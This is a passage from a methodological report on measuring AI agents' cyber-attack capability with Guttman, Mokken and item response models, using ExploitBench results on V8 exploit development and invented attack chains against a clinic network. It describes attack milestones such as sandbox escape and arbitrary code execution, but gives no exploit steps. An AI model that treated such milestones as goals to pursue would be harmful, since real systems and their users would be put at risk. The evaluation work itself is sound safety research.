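A test of the order is informative only if a model can reach a harder milestone without reaching an easier one. The most direct way to allow this is to give every model a prepared start at every milestone, as in the invented matrix. This takes at least one run per milestone, and the runs are somewhat artificial because an agent placed inside a network lacks what it would have learned by breaking in. Evaluators have to decide how much of that knowledge to provide, and a detailed briefing can make a late milestone too easy.

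Parallel branches provide a partial test without prepared starts. In four of the six pairs of milestones in the clinic attack (Entry with each of the others, and Control with Shutdown), one milestone must be reached before the other. Only Records and Control, and Records and Shutdown, can be reached in either order. An analyst should calculate the errors for those two pairs separately, because the other four can only make the scale look better.

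Evaluators can also check each milestone independently, so that an agent can earn a later one by any route it finds, even one that skips earlier milestones. This works only if the target allows such skipping. On a strictly gated network, where each milestone requires the one before it, independent checks would still produce a perfect scale.

### The flags of ExploitBench

ExploitBench uses independent checks. Lee and Brumley built it from 41 known and already patched bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent gets the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to turn the bug into a working attack. There are 16 flags in five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

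- Tier 5 has two flags for running the code that the patch changed.
- Tier 4 has three for triggering the bug, for example by causing a crash.
- Tier 3 has four for gaining controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks.
- Tier 2 has five for gaining access or information beyond the sandbox.
- Tier 1 has two for taking control of what the program does next, the higher of which requires running code of the attacker's choice.

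Programs check all the flags, with no human or AI judge. For Tier 5, they record which lines of code ran. For Tier 4, they mainly compare how the vulnerable and repaired versions behave. The checks for the upper three tiers use values or locations that change each round, and the attack has to work in all three rounds, which guards against answers copied from an earlier attempt. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, and none earned credit that way.

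Agents are told that the flags are independent and that earning a higher one doesn't require all the lower ones, although the paper presents each tier as making the next one possible. Agents may submit unlimited attempts and keep any flag they earn, even if later attempts don't earn it again. The results can therefore include exceptions to the order.

The table below gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag in a tier across three runs per bug. The last column comes from comparing these figures with the benchmark's website.

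| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 3 or higher without Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
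| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ran attacker-chosen code on all 18 of its Tier 1 bugs. GPT-5.5 reached only the lower Tier 1 flag in these runs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 bugs for Mythos Preview when runs in which the software prompted agents to keep going are included. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, and they write that the company ran the Claude models itself and that Lee and Brumley then verified the results. The benchmark paper instead states that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. It also counts six public models at Tier 3 in its conclusion, although its table has five.

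For every model, the counts fall or stay level from one tier to the next, so the order of impact is also the order of difficulty. But these counts don't show whether a model earned a higher flag without a lower one on the same bug. Lee and Brumley's website, *Real exploitation is a ladder*, lists the highest tier that each model reached on each bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Tier 4 or higher on 26 bugs but earned a Tier 4 flag on only 23, so it must have earned a Tier 3 flag without any from Tier 4 on the other three. The same subtraction gives two cases for GPT-5.5, two for GLM 5.1 and one for Mythos Preview, for a total of eight. This assumes that the website and the paper draw on the same runs, which is likely because their figures for the other five models match exactly.

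A plausible explanation is that Tier 4 requires a visible fault, while an agent with good control of a bug can use it without crashing anything. This fits Lee and Brumley's timeline of one Mythos Preview run, in which the agent earned all four Tier 3 flags before the flag for a crash. Tier 4 may therefore be more a side effect of most attacks than a step toward Tier 3.

Mythos Preview may also have reached Tier 1 on one bug without earning a Tier 2 flag, since the website lists it at Tier 2 or higher on 22 bugs and the table shows Tier 2 flags on only 21. This evidence is weaker, because the paper's text also gives 21 for Tier 2 or higher. Such a gap could arise without any lack of skill, because a run ends as soon as the agent earns the top flag, possibly before it has demonstrated the lower ones. An analyst should code flags missing for this reason as never attempted.

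Nine models tested on 41 bugs give 369 rows and 1,845 tier results. Even counting the doubtful case, reproducibility is about 0.99 and the coefficient of scalability is about 0.94. These figures overstate the evidence for a cumulative order. Guessing the majority result for each tier would be right 83% of the time, because nearly every model reaches Tier 5 and few reach the top two tiers. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since an agent can't trigger a bug in code it hasn't run.

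The comparison between Tiers 3 and 4 is more informative because a model could earn Tier 3 without Tier 4. Models reached Tier 3 in 89 rows, and 8 of those had no Tier 4 flag, compared with about 48 expected if the tiers were unrelated. This is good evidence that models have a strong tendency to earn Tier 4 along with Tier 3, though the pattern may partly reflect some bugs being easier at both tiers. The 8 exceptions show that the order isn't strict, and combining three runs can hide others when one run supplies a Tier 4 flag that another lacked.

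The order of tiers within a row also doesn't establish which model is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Tier 3 on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. These differences are small, but they are a reason to compare the two models on each tier before ranking them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, plots the average share of the 16 flags earned, which can't show this kind of difference.

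Some scoring rules remove all exceptions to the order. Generality Labs adapted Lee and Brumley's benchmark for another testing framework, and that version gives a run the full 16 points for reaching the top flag, whatever else it earned. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward a complete attack, but testing the order requires the separate flags, because the full score credits the agent with every lower step whether or not the agent demonstrated it.

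## Measuring how well milestones scale with Mokken's method

Guttman's method counts even an unlucky failure as evidence against the milestones' order. Robert Mokken replaced Guttman's fixed rule with a probabilistic one. A more able model can miss an easier milestone, but its chance of reaching each milestone must be at least as high as a weaker model's.

### From a rule to a probability

In Mokken's method, each milestone has a curve that shows how the chance of reaching it changes with ability, θ. Under Guttman's rule, the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at the ability the milestone requires. Mokken's method lets the curve rise gradually and take any shape, as long as it never falls. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) calls this approach nonparametric.

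Exceptions to the difficulty order are normal under this view. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of reaching an easy milestone and a 30% chance of reaching a hard one, each from its own prepared start. The probability that it fails the easy one and reaches the hard one is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. If the chances are 60% and 50%, that probability is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%, so one in five models at that level would break the order even though the first milestone is easier.

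### What each assumption allows an evaluator to claim

Mokken's method rests on two sets of assumptions, which Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, set out in detail. The less demanding set, monotone homogeneity, has three parts:

- All the milestones measure one latent ability.
- Among models with the same ability, reaching one milestone doesn't change the chance of reaching another (local independence).
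- The chance of reaching a milestone never falls as ability rises (monotonicity).

Any of Mokken's three assumptions can fail on a cyber range. A chain that requires two separate skills violates unidimensionality. A password that an agent finds at one milestone and uses at the next violates local independence. So does a gate, where missing one milestone makes the next impossible. The crash flag in ExploitBench may violate monotonicity if the most skilled agents are the least likely to cause a crash.

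If all three hold, evaluators can rank models by the number of milestones they reach, because a model with a higher count will, on average, have more of the ability. The count doesn't show how much more, or which milestones the model reached.

The more demanding set of assumptions, double monotonicity, adds that the curves of different milestones don't cross. The milestones then keep the same difficulty order at every level of ability, apart from possible ties, which is called invariant item ordering. This justifies the more useful claim that a model with a count of 5 can probably do what a model with a count of 4 can do, plus something harder. An evaluator who infers from milestone 5 that a model can also do milestones 1 to 4 needs this fourth assumption as well as the first three.

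Researchers who use Mokken's method often skip its checks. Sijtsma and van der Ark looked at 91 recent articles that used the method. Of these, 97% reported the scalability coefficients described below, but only 32% reported checking monotonicity and 22% reported checking the item order.

### The coefficient H

Mokken adapted the scalability coefficient H from the work of the American psychologist Jane Loevinger. For a pair of milestones, it compares the number of Guttman errors (harder one reached, easier one failed) with the number that chance would produce:

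H = 1 − (observed errors ÷ errors expected if the milestones were unrelated)

To get the number of errors expected by chance, the analyst multiplies the number of models that fail the easier milestone by the number that reach the harder one, then divides by the total number of models. H is 1 if there are no errors, 0 if there are as many as expected, and negative if there are more.

The table applies this to the previous section's matrix of eight models and four milestones. In that matrix, model 7 breaks the order of milestones A and B, and model 4 breaks the order of C and D.

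| Pair | Models that fail the easier one | Models that reach the harder one | Expected errors | Observed errors | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A–C | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B–C | 3 | 3 | 1.125 | 0 | 1 |
| B–D | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| C–D | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| All pairs | | | 5.625 | 2 | 0.64 |

H for the whole scale is calculated from the total observed and expected errors, 1 − 2/5.625 = 0.64, not by averaging the values for the six pairs. H for a single milestone uses only the pairs that include it. A has one error against 2.5 expected, so its H is 0.60. D also has an H of 0.60, and B and C each have 0.68.

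By convention, an H from 0.3 to 0.4 indicates a weak scale, from 0.4 to 0.5 a medium one, and 0.5 or more a strong one. Below 0.3, the items don't form a scale. Mokken's formal definition also requires every pair of items to have a positive H and every item's H to reach a minimum the analyst chooses, usually 0.3. The invented matrix meets all these conditions and counts as a strong scale, although its reproducibility, calculated by comparing rows with their totals, was 0.875, below Guttman's standard.

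The cut-offs are arbitrary. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a known weakness of the coefficient for single items, which it uses to search AI benchmarks for invalid questions.

Like reproducibility, H is informative only when errors are possible. Full runs of a gated chain can't contain errors, so H equals 1 for every pair that has any expected errors. ExploitBench does allow errors, and its Tiers 3 and 4 have 8 against about 48 expected. This gives an H of about 0.83, though differences between the bugs may account for part of that value.

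### Weak neighbours in a strong scale

The strong overall value in the invented matrix comes from the four pairs without errors. Three of those pairs are at least two places apart in difficulty, where errors are less likely anyway. For A and B, and for C and D, the difficulty order predicts the results only slightly better than chance. The matrix therefore provides evidence that a model that can do C can also do A, but little evidence that a model that can do B can also do A.

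Unreliable order between neighbouring steps is easier to miss in a longer chain. The 32 steps of The Last Ones form 496 pairs, and only 31 of them are neighbours, so an analyst could still find a high H for the whole chain. Reports usually compare models that stopped a few steps apart, so it makes sense to publish the coefficients for neighbouring pairs as well.

Neighbouring milestones can have a low H even when nothing is wrong with them. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen, in *The Mokken Scale*, show that H can vary widely even when Mokken's assumptions hold perfectly. It falls when two milestones are close in difficulty and when their curves rise slowly. Like reproducibility, it depends on which models the evaluators test. If every model had the 60% and 50% chances from the earlier example, 20% of them would break the order, the same share expected by chance, and H would be 0. Testing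 a wider range of models would raise H, up to a point.

Roskam and colleagues conclude that H measures closeness to a perfect Guttman scale and doesn't test Mokken's own assumptions. Sijtsma and van der Ark largely accept this limit. They use H to find items that separate strong respondents from weak ones and check the assumptions separately. This use is also safer for attack chains, because an evaluator who dropped every milestone with a low H could lose steps that fit the scale but are close to another step in difficulty.

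A set of questions can also have a passable overall H value when it measures two separate traits. Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed a 14-question personality survey of 541 heart patients. Half the questions concern negative feelings and half concern shyness with others. The two halves had H values of 0.55 and 0.52. All 14 questions together had an H of 0.36, above the usual minimum, although two pairs of questions had negative values.

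Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend looking for such splits with a program that sorts items into scales, run repeatedly as the minimum H is raised from 0 to 0.55. The program kept 13 of the 14 questions on one scale at minimums up to 0.30 and separated the two traits at 0.40. An evaluator could use the same procedure to check whether the web and network milestones of a chain belong on one scale.

### Why eight models can't settle it

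The overall result for the invented matrix is some evidence that the four milestones have something in common. If they were unrelated, the number of errors would average 5.625, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The observed count of two is about 2.3 standard deviations below that average.

The neighbouring pairs are less informative. Even a perfect result for A and B would have been weak evidence. If the two milestones were unrelated, and six of the eight models still reached A and five reached B, there would be at most one error 64% of the time and no errors 11% of the time.

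One changed result can also change the coefficients a lot. If model 8 had reached B, H for A and B would have dropped from 0.20 to −0.33, and H for the whole scale from 0.64 to 0.43, which is only medium. If model 7 had failed B instead, H would have been 1 for the pair and 0.83 for the scale.

Even the difficulty order is uncertain, because A is ahead of B by only one model. *Bias in Point Estimates and Standard Errors* explains that the order in a sample can differ from the true order by chance, and that this biases the scalability coefficients because the analyst uses the sample order to decide what counts as an error.

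Samples in psychology are far larger. Simulation studies suggest using 250 to 500 respondents when the items are good and 1,250 to 1,750 when they are poor. The shyness scale had an H of 0.52 in a sample of 541 patients, but Sijtsma and van der Ark classed it as medium because, even with that many patients, the standard error of 0.02 meant the true value could be below 0.5.

Repeating the runs adds rows but doesn't fully solve the problem. Ten runs of each of eight models give 80 rows, but runs of the same model resemble each other, much like pupils at the same school. Koopman, Zijlstra and Van der Ark (2022), in *A two-step, test-guided Mokken scale analysis, for nonclustered and clustered data*, developed a version of the item-sorting program for such grouped data and demonstrated it on a survey of quality of life in schools. A method like this can keep an evaluator from treating the 80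 rows as 80 independent models, but the data would still lack variety because they come from only eight models.

### Checking for curves that cross

A high H doesn't show that milestones keep the same order for every model. Milestones whose curves cross can have the same H as milestones whose curves don't, as Sijtsma, Meijer and van der Ark (2011) point out in *Mokken scale analysis as time goes by*. In the survey of heart patients, both halves had an H above 0.5, but only four of the 14 questions showed no sign of changing order under the strictest check.

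To check whether two milestones keep the same order of difficulty, an analyst counts how many of the other milestones each model reached and splits the models into low and high scorers on that count. The count excludes the two milestones being checked so that their results don't affect which group a model falls into. The analyst then compares the two milestones' success rates within each group. If the milestone that is easier for low scorers is harder for high scorers, the curves relating success rate to model ability may cross.

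Suppose 80 models try every milestone of a chain from prepared starts. Two of the milestones are breaking in through a website and moving from one machine to another. Half the models belong to one developer's family, which is good at web attacks and poor at moving between machines. This family is also strong at the rest of the chain, so it accounts for 32 of the 40 high scorers.

| Group | Models | Break in through a website | Move to another machine |
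|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers on the other milestones | 40 | 12 (30%) | 18 (45%) |
| High scorers on the other milestones | 40 | 32 (80%) | 22 (55%) |
| The web-attack family | 40 | 32 (80%) | 18 (45%) |
| All other models | 40 | 12 (30%) | 22 (55%) |

Both success rates rise with the score, so neither milestone shows a problem with monotonicity. But their order reverses, because low scorers succeed more often at moving between machines than at the web attack, and high scorers do the opposite. The last two rows show that the reversal follows the difference between families. A model that reaches only one of the two milestones has probably reached the web attack if it belongs to this family, and the move between machines if it belongs to another.

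The gap among low scorers is only six models, so the analyst should test whether chance could explain it. On a long chain with hundreds of milestone pairs, some curves will appear to cross by chance. The analyst could also miss a real difference. If the family had been spread evenly over low and high scorers, the two milestones might have kept the same order in both groups, and only a comparison between families would have exposed the difference. Sijtsma and van der Ark therefore end their procedure by repeating the analysis in meaningful subgroups. For AI models, grouping by developer is an obvious choice.

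Analysts can test monotonicity with a similar comparison, by plotting one milestone's success rate against the number of other milestones reached. The plot is worth inspecting because Crit, the summary index often used for this check, did poorly in simulations even with large samples.

### Two studies of language models

Two studies from 2026 applied ideas from Mokken's method to language models, both on ordinary benchmarks.

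Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, looked for faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. They reasoned that if all questions measure one ability, success on one should go with success on the others. Their coefficient, the signed isotonic R², measures this for two questions at a time. The analyst finds the curve that best predicts results on the second question from results on the first without ever falling, then calculates

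R² = 1 − (squared error using the curve ÷ squared error using the average)

The coefficient for a pair of questions is the share of the variation in the second that the first can explain, with a minus sign if success on one tends to go with failure on the other. A question's score is its average coefficient with all the others, and a human reviewer checks the lowest-scoring questions first.

Hardy and colleagues tested the method on three AI benchmarks and two sets of human test results in which earlier reviews had identified bad questions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen bad question would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The new coefficient scored 0.908 on HS Math, 0.873 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 0.861 on five subjects from MMLU (a broad knowledge test), and 0.983 on the human data. It beat every other method on HS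 Math and the human data, and came within about 0.01 of the best on GSM8K and MMLU.

They also repeated the comparison with random samples of 50 respondents and 200 questions. The new coefficient had the best average rank of more than 100 statistics, at 12.7, while Loevinger's H for single items averaged 35.3. That is encouraging for AI evaluations, which often test few models, although most cyber ranges have been used to test far fewer than 50.

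These scores may overstate how well the method finds bad questions. Some of the labels came from Truong and colleagues, who had used related statistics to find suspect questions, so faults that such statistics miss may have gone unlabeled.

A good score on this coefficient also doesn't establish a cumulative order. For pass/fail results, the R² of two positively related items is their squared correlation, which can't reach 1 if one item is easier than the other. In the invented matrix, no model breaks the order of A and D, so their H is 1. Their R² is only 0.11, because most models that reach A still fail D. A perfectly cumulative chain with well-spaced milestones could therefore score poorly on this measure.

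Hardy and colleagues add that their method can't detect items that work poorly only for certain groups, and that it may flag too many items when a test measures several traits. The method would therefore be unsuitable for the web-attack family.

The second study, *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the order itself. *ZipBench* develops a way to shorten benchmarks, and part of its theory assumes that each benchmark measures one ability and that success becomes less likely as questions get harder relative to a model's ability. Huang and colleagues checked this on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and Winogrande, with 20 language models on each. They arranged the questions by estimated difficulty and plotted each model's success rate. The rate started high, dropped around a certain difficulty and then stayed low, and the drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger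 models. They call this a "probabilistic Guttman / Mokken response pattern".

The plots are reasonable evidence that the 20 models share a rough difficulty order, which is relevant to invariant item ordering. But they test it only loosely, because the trend lines are moving averages over many questions and can fall smoothly even if many pairs of questions swap order from one model to another. Huang and colleagues report no H for this check. The difficulty estimates also come from a statistical model fitted to language models' results, so the fitting partly produces the downward slope. The statistical model describes each question with five numbers besides its difficulty, so it can represent more than one ability.

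Huang and colleagues note that if half of a benchmark tested language and half mathematics, two models with the same total could have quite different abilities. They therefore shorten each measure in a mixed benchmark separately. The same problem applies to attack chains, because they mix skills by design.

Neither study shows that attack milestones form a Mokken scale, because both looked for the pattern in separate questions that a model can attempt without passing earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also shortened several agent benchmarks, but did not check these for the pattern. A comparable test for attack chains would need many models from several developers, each given a prepared start at every milestone.

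## Item response models for steps that depend on each other

Mokken's method can justify ranking AI agents, but it can't estimate how likely a particular agent is to reach a particular milestone. An item response model can, because it assumes a specific curve relating ability to success. The usual versions of these models treat every milestone as a separate question, which is a mistake for a gated chain, where an agent must reach one milestone before it can attempt the next.

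### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Georg Rasch's model gives each agent an ability θ and each milestone a difficulty b. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent has a 50% chance of achieving a milestone when its ability equals the milestone's difficulty. Both are measured in logits (log-odds), so one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72. An agent with ability θ = 1 has a 73% chance at a milestone of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

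The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends item response theory as a foundation for testing AI agents and gives the two-parameter logistic model as a common form. In this model, an agent's chance of completing a step is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the step's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance changes with difficulty. With a = 2, an agent of ability 1 has an 88% chance at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2. With a = 0.5, its chances are 62% and 38%.

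Rasch curves all have the same slope, so they never cross, and the milestones keep the same order of difficulty for every agent. In a two-parameter model, the order can change with the agent's ability because curves with different slopes can cross. Suppose one milestone has difficulty b = 0 and slope a = 0.5, and another has b = 0.5 and a = 2. An agent with ability θ = −1 has a 38% chance of reaching the first milestone and a 5% chance of reaching the second. An agent with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of reaching the first and a 95% chance of reaching the second, so the milestone with the higher b is easier for that agent.

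The main advantage of either model is that it gives ability a unit of measurement. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that a plain count of successes only ranks respondents, while abilities in logits have such a unit. That unit depends on the assumed curve being right and on having enough agents to estimate it. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that even 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well.

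### Why gated milestones can't be separate items

These models calculate the probability of an agent's row in the response matrix by multiplying the probabilities of the individual milestones. This is correct only if the milestones are locally independent, which they are not when one gates another.

Suppose an agent passes the first of two gated milestones half the time and, once there, passes the second half the time. Its full runs reach the first milestone 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Treating the two as separate items gives the wrong frequency for every pattern:

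| Result | Actual frequency | Frequency if treated as separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches both | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reaches only the first | 25% | 37.5% |
| Reaches only the second | 0% | 12.5% |
| Reaches neither | 50% | 37.5% |

The error also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose a chain has a hard first milestone and four more that every agent completes once it is inside. An agent gets inside in 5 of 10 runs. Its part of the matrix has 50 entries, 25 successes and 25 failures, but the ten first-milestone results determine the other 40. If the difficulty of all five milestones is set at 0, a Rasch model fitted to the 50 entries estimates the agent's ability as 0, with a standard error of 1/√(50 × 0.25) = 0.28 logits. Using only the ten first-milestone results gives a standard error of 1/√(10 × 0.25) = 0.63. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's chance of getting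 inside should run from 22% to 78%, but the analyst would report 36% to 64%.

Each success at the first milestone has been counted five times. Federiakin notes that measurement error becomes very small on a long enough test, which is useful when the questions don't depend on each other. On a gated chain, designers could shrink the error in the same way just by splitting an easy step into more pieces. The two-parameter model makes the problem worse because it estimates extremely high discrimination for five milestones with identical results.

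Analysts can look for less obvious dependence in the residuals, the differences between actual results and the fitted model's predictions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which models verdicts on AI outputs, does this with Q₃, the correlation between two items' residuals. It compares the observed correlations with those from simulated data in which local independence holds exactly, and flags any pair whose correlation is above the 95th percentile of the simulated values. An evaluator already knows where the gates are, but a check like this could reveal dependence between ungated milestones, such as two that rely on the same password.

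### Treating the chain as one response

A better approach is to treat each run as a single response with an ordered result. Let Y be the number of milestones a run reaches before it stops, from 0 to K. Three standard models describe Y with an ability θ and one step parameter, δₖ, for each milestone k:

- The graded response model gives the chance of getting at least as far as milestone k: P(Y ≥ k) = σ(θ − δₖ). Here δₖ is the ability at which half of all runs, counted from the beginning, get to k or further.
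- The partial credit model compares stopping at k with stopping at k − 1: P(Y = k, given that Y is k − 1 or k) = σ(θ − δₖ). Here δₖ is the ability at which those two results are equally likely.
- The sequential model gives the chance of passing step k once the run has reached it: P(Y ≥ k, given Y ≥ k − 1) = σ(θ − δₖ). Here δₖ is the ability at which half of the runs that attempt step k pass it.

For an agent with θ = 1 and three steps with parameters −1, 0 and 2, σ(θ − δₖ) is 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27 in all three models, but these values have a different meaning in each model.

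In the graded model, the three values are the probabilities of reaching at least one, two and three milestones. The difference between consecutive probabilities is the chance that the run stops between those two milestones, so the probability of reaching exactly one milestone is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15.

In the sequential model, the chances multiply. A run that stops after r milestones has passed r steps and failed the next:

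P(Y = r) = σ(θ − δ₁) × … × σ(θ − δᵣ) × [1 − σ(θ − δᵣ₊₁)]

The last factor drops out for a complete run, so the chance of completing the chain is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.17.

In the partial credit model, each result r has a weight of exp[rθ − (δ₁ + … + δᵣ)], and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The weights here are 1, 7.39, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 35.86.

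| Result of the run | Graded | Partial credit | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milestone | 11.9% | 2.8% | 11.9% |
| Milestone 1 only | 15.0% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Milestones 1 and 2 | 46.2% | 56.0% | 47.1% |
| All three | 26.9% | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| Average number reached | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.70 |

A step parameter of 2 is therefore not comparable between reports that used different models.

The models differ in how luck enters a run. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, derives the graded model from a single draw of luck per run. The draw is added to the agent's ability, and the sum is compared with every threshold, so a lucky draw helps at all of them. In the sequential model, the agent gets a new draw at each step, and the first failure ends the run.

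If the agent attempts all three milestones independently, as it could from prepared starts, and the analyst discards every result that breaks the cumulative order, the number of milestones reached in the remaining results follows the partial credit model. Tutz proves this, and the psychometrician David Andrich had published a slightly different form of the proposition earlier. In the example, the analyst would discard 16% of the results. A gate keeps those results but ends each one at the first failure, as the sequential model describes.

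### Steps out of order

In the graded model, the step parameters can't decrease along the chain. Suppose the second and third were swapped, giving −1, 2 and 0. The agent would then have a 27% chance of reaching at least milestone 2 and a 73% chance of reaching at least milestone 3, so the chance of stopping at milestone 2 would be −46%. The order of the parameters follows from arithmetic, so evaluators can't use it as evidence that later steps are harder.

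The sequential model has no such restriction. Swapping the parameters leaves the chance of completing the chain at 17%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but the run now stops after milestone 1 with probability 64% and after milestone 2 with probability 6%. The third step is now easier than the second for an agent that gets to try it, as in the clinic attack, where an easy Shutdown step follows a hard Control step. A sequential model can represent Shutdown as easy, whereas a graded model fitted to full runs has to place Shutdown's threshold at or above Control's.

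Researchers have long disagreed about reversed thresholds in the partial credit model. If δ₂ is higher than δ₃, stopping at milestone 2 is never the most likely result, whatever the agent's ability. With the swapped parameters, the example agent stops after milestone 1 in 40% of runs, stops after milestone 2 in 15% and completes the chain in 40%. Andrich considers reversed thresholds an anomaly, a sign that the categories don't work as their designers intended. Tutz answers that the model doesn't require ordered thresholds, and that the categories are ordered because only cumulative patterns are allowed.

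Andrich's position makes sense for exam grades. If "credit" is not the most likely grade at any level of ability, that suggests the examiners drew the grade boundaries badly. His position is less convincing for an attack chain. Few runs will stop after a hard step when the next step is easy, but the milestone between the two steps is still a real event.

### Which model suits an attack chain

The sequential model is the natural choice for a strictly gated chain because its parameters measure what an evaluator would want to know about each step, which is how hard it is for an agent that reaches it.

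The partial credit model is a weaker candidate than the sequential model, despite its name and history. When Geoff Masters proposed it in 1982, one of his illustrations was the arithmetic problem √(9.0/0.3 − 5), which a pupil solves by dividing, then subtracting, then taking the root. Masters wrote that the difficulty of the third step governs how likely someone who has already reached level 2 is to complete it. Tutz points out that this describes the sequential model. For step 2, the partial credit model compares only runs that stopped at milestone 1 with runs that stopped at milestone 2. It leaves out runs that went on to milestone 3, although they passed step 2 as well. In the example, σ(θ − δ₂) is 73%, but under the partial credit model 79% of the runs that reach milestone 1 go on to pass step 2.

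The graded model fits better when agents can reach the same milestone by several routes. Agents skipped a planned step on Zero Energy and sometimes a whole tier on ExploitBench, so "passed step 2 after step 1" doesn't describe those runs. An evaluator can still ask how severe an outcome each run achieved, and "at least this severe" has a clear meaning whichever route the agent took. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) compares the graded model to a judge placing an actor's performance in a category, which requires no assumption about how the actor got there.

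Another advantage of the graded model is that merging neighbouring milestones leaves the other thresholds unchanged. In the sequential model, a single step can't exactly replace two merged ones. For example, if two steps each have a parameter of 0, an agent with θ = 0 has a 25% chance of passing both and an agent with θ = 2 has a 78% chance. A single step that gave the first agent a 25% chance would give the second only a 71% chance. Evaluators who use the sequential model should therefore settle the list of milestones before comparing parameters.

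Under the partial credit model, once the step parameters are known, an agent's average number of milestones contains all the information about its ability. The case for using the model is that some reports, including several on The Last Ones, give only that average.

The sequential model can distinguish agents that average the same number of milestones. Suppose two agents each make two runs on the three-step chain with parameters −1, 0 and 2. Both of the first agent's runs stop after milestone 1. The second agent fails immediately in one run and reaches milestone 2 in the other. Both average one milestone, so the partial credit model gives them the same ability estimate. The sequential model estimates −0.5 for the first agent and −0.1 for the second, which alone passed step 2. This difference means little with only two runs each, but it could matter over many runs.

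None of the three models can represent a fork in the chain. In the clinic attack, a run can reach Records without Control or Control without Records, and a single ordered result can't show which happened. One solution is to extend the sequential model by modeling the chance of reaching each milestone given only the milestones it requires. Tutz describes a related family of tree models, most of which use a separate ability for each branching point. An evaluator could use one to measure skill at breaking in separately from skill at moving through a network, though each additional ability requires more data to estimate.

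### Steps that a run never reached

In the sequential model, the probability of a run depends only on the steps it reached. If a run on a five-step chain passes two steps and fails the third, its probability is σ(θ − δ₁) × σ(θ − δ₂) × [1 − σ(θ − δ₃)], with no factors for steps 4 and 5. An ordinary Rasch model gives the same expression if the analyst leaves those two cells of the response matrix blank. Evaluators can therefore fit the sequential model with standard Rasch software, provided they code unreached steps as missing, not as failures.

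This also removes the double counting. In the example with one hard milestone and four automatic ones, each of the five failed runs contributes one failure. The successes at the automatic steps show that those steps are easy and add almost nothing to the ability estimate.

Leaving the cells blank is legitimate because the failure that caused them is already in the data, and because the model assumes that the same θ governs every step. If runs differ in a way the model doesn't include, the blanks mislead. Suppose that half of an agent's runs happen to start with a good plan and have an 80% chance at every step, while the other half start with a bad plan and have a 20% chance. From prepared starts, with the same mix of plans, each of three steps would have a 50% success rate. In full runs, the bad plans drop out early:

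| Step | Runs that attempt it | Attempts with a good plan | Success rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 34% | 94% | 76% |

Three equally hard steps appear to get easier along the chain. Letting ability vary from run to run would correct much of this distortion, but this assumes that the same ability matters at every step. If step 3 needs a skill that steps 1 and 2 don't, full runs can't show how the agents that stopped early would have done on it. That information can only come from runs that start at step 3 with the earlier steps already completed.

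Blanks not caused by a gate need more caution. An agent may skip a milestone because it judged the milestone too hard, and treating that blank as missing data then overstates the agent's ability.

Unreached steps should count as failures only when the question is about the whole chain. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent shuts down the clinic should include every run, even those that ended before the shutdown step. The resulting rate measures the agent's performance in this scenario, but it is weak evidence of how hard the shutdown itself is.

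### A staged trial in a biology laboratory

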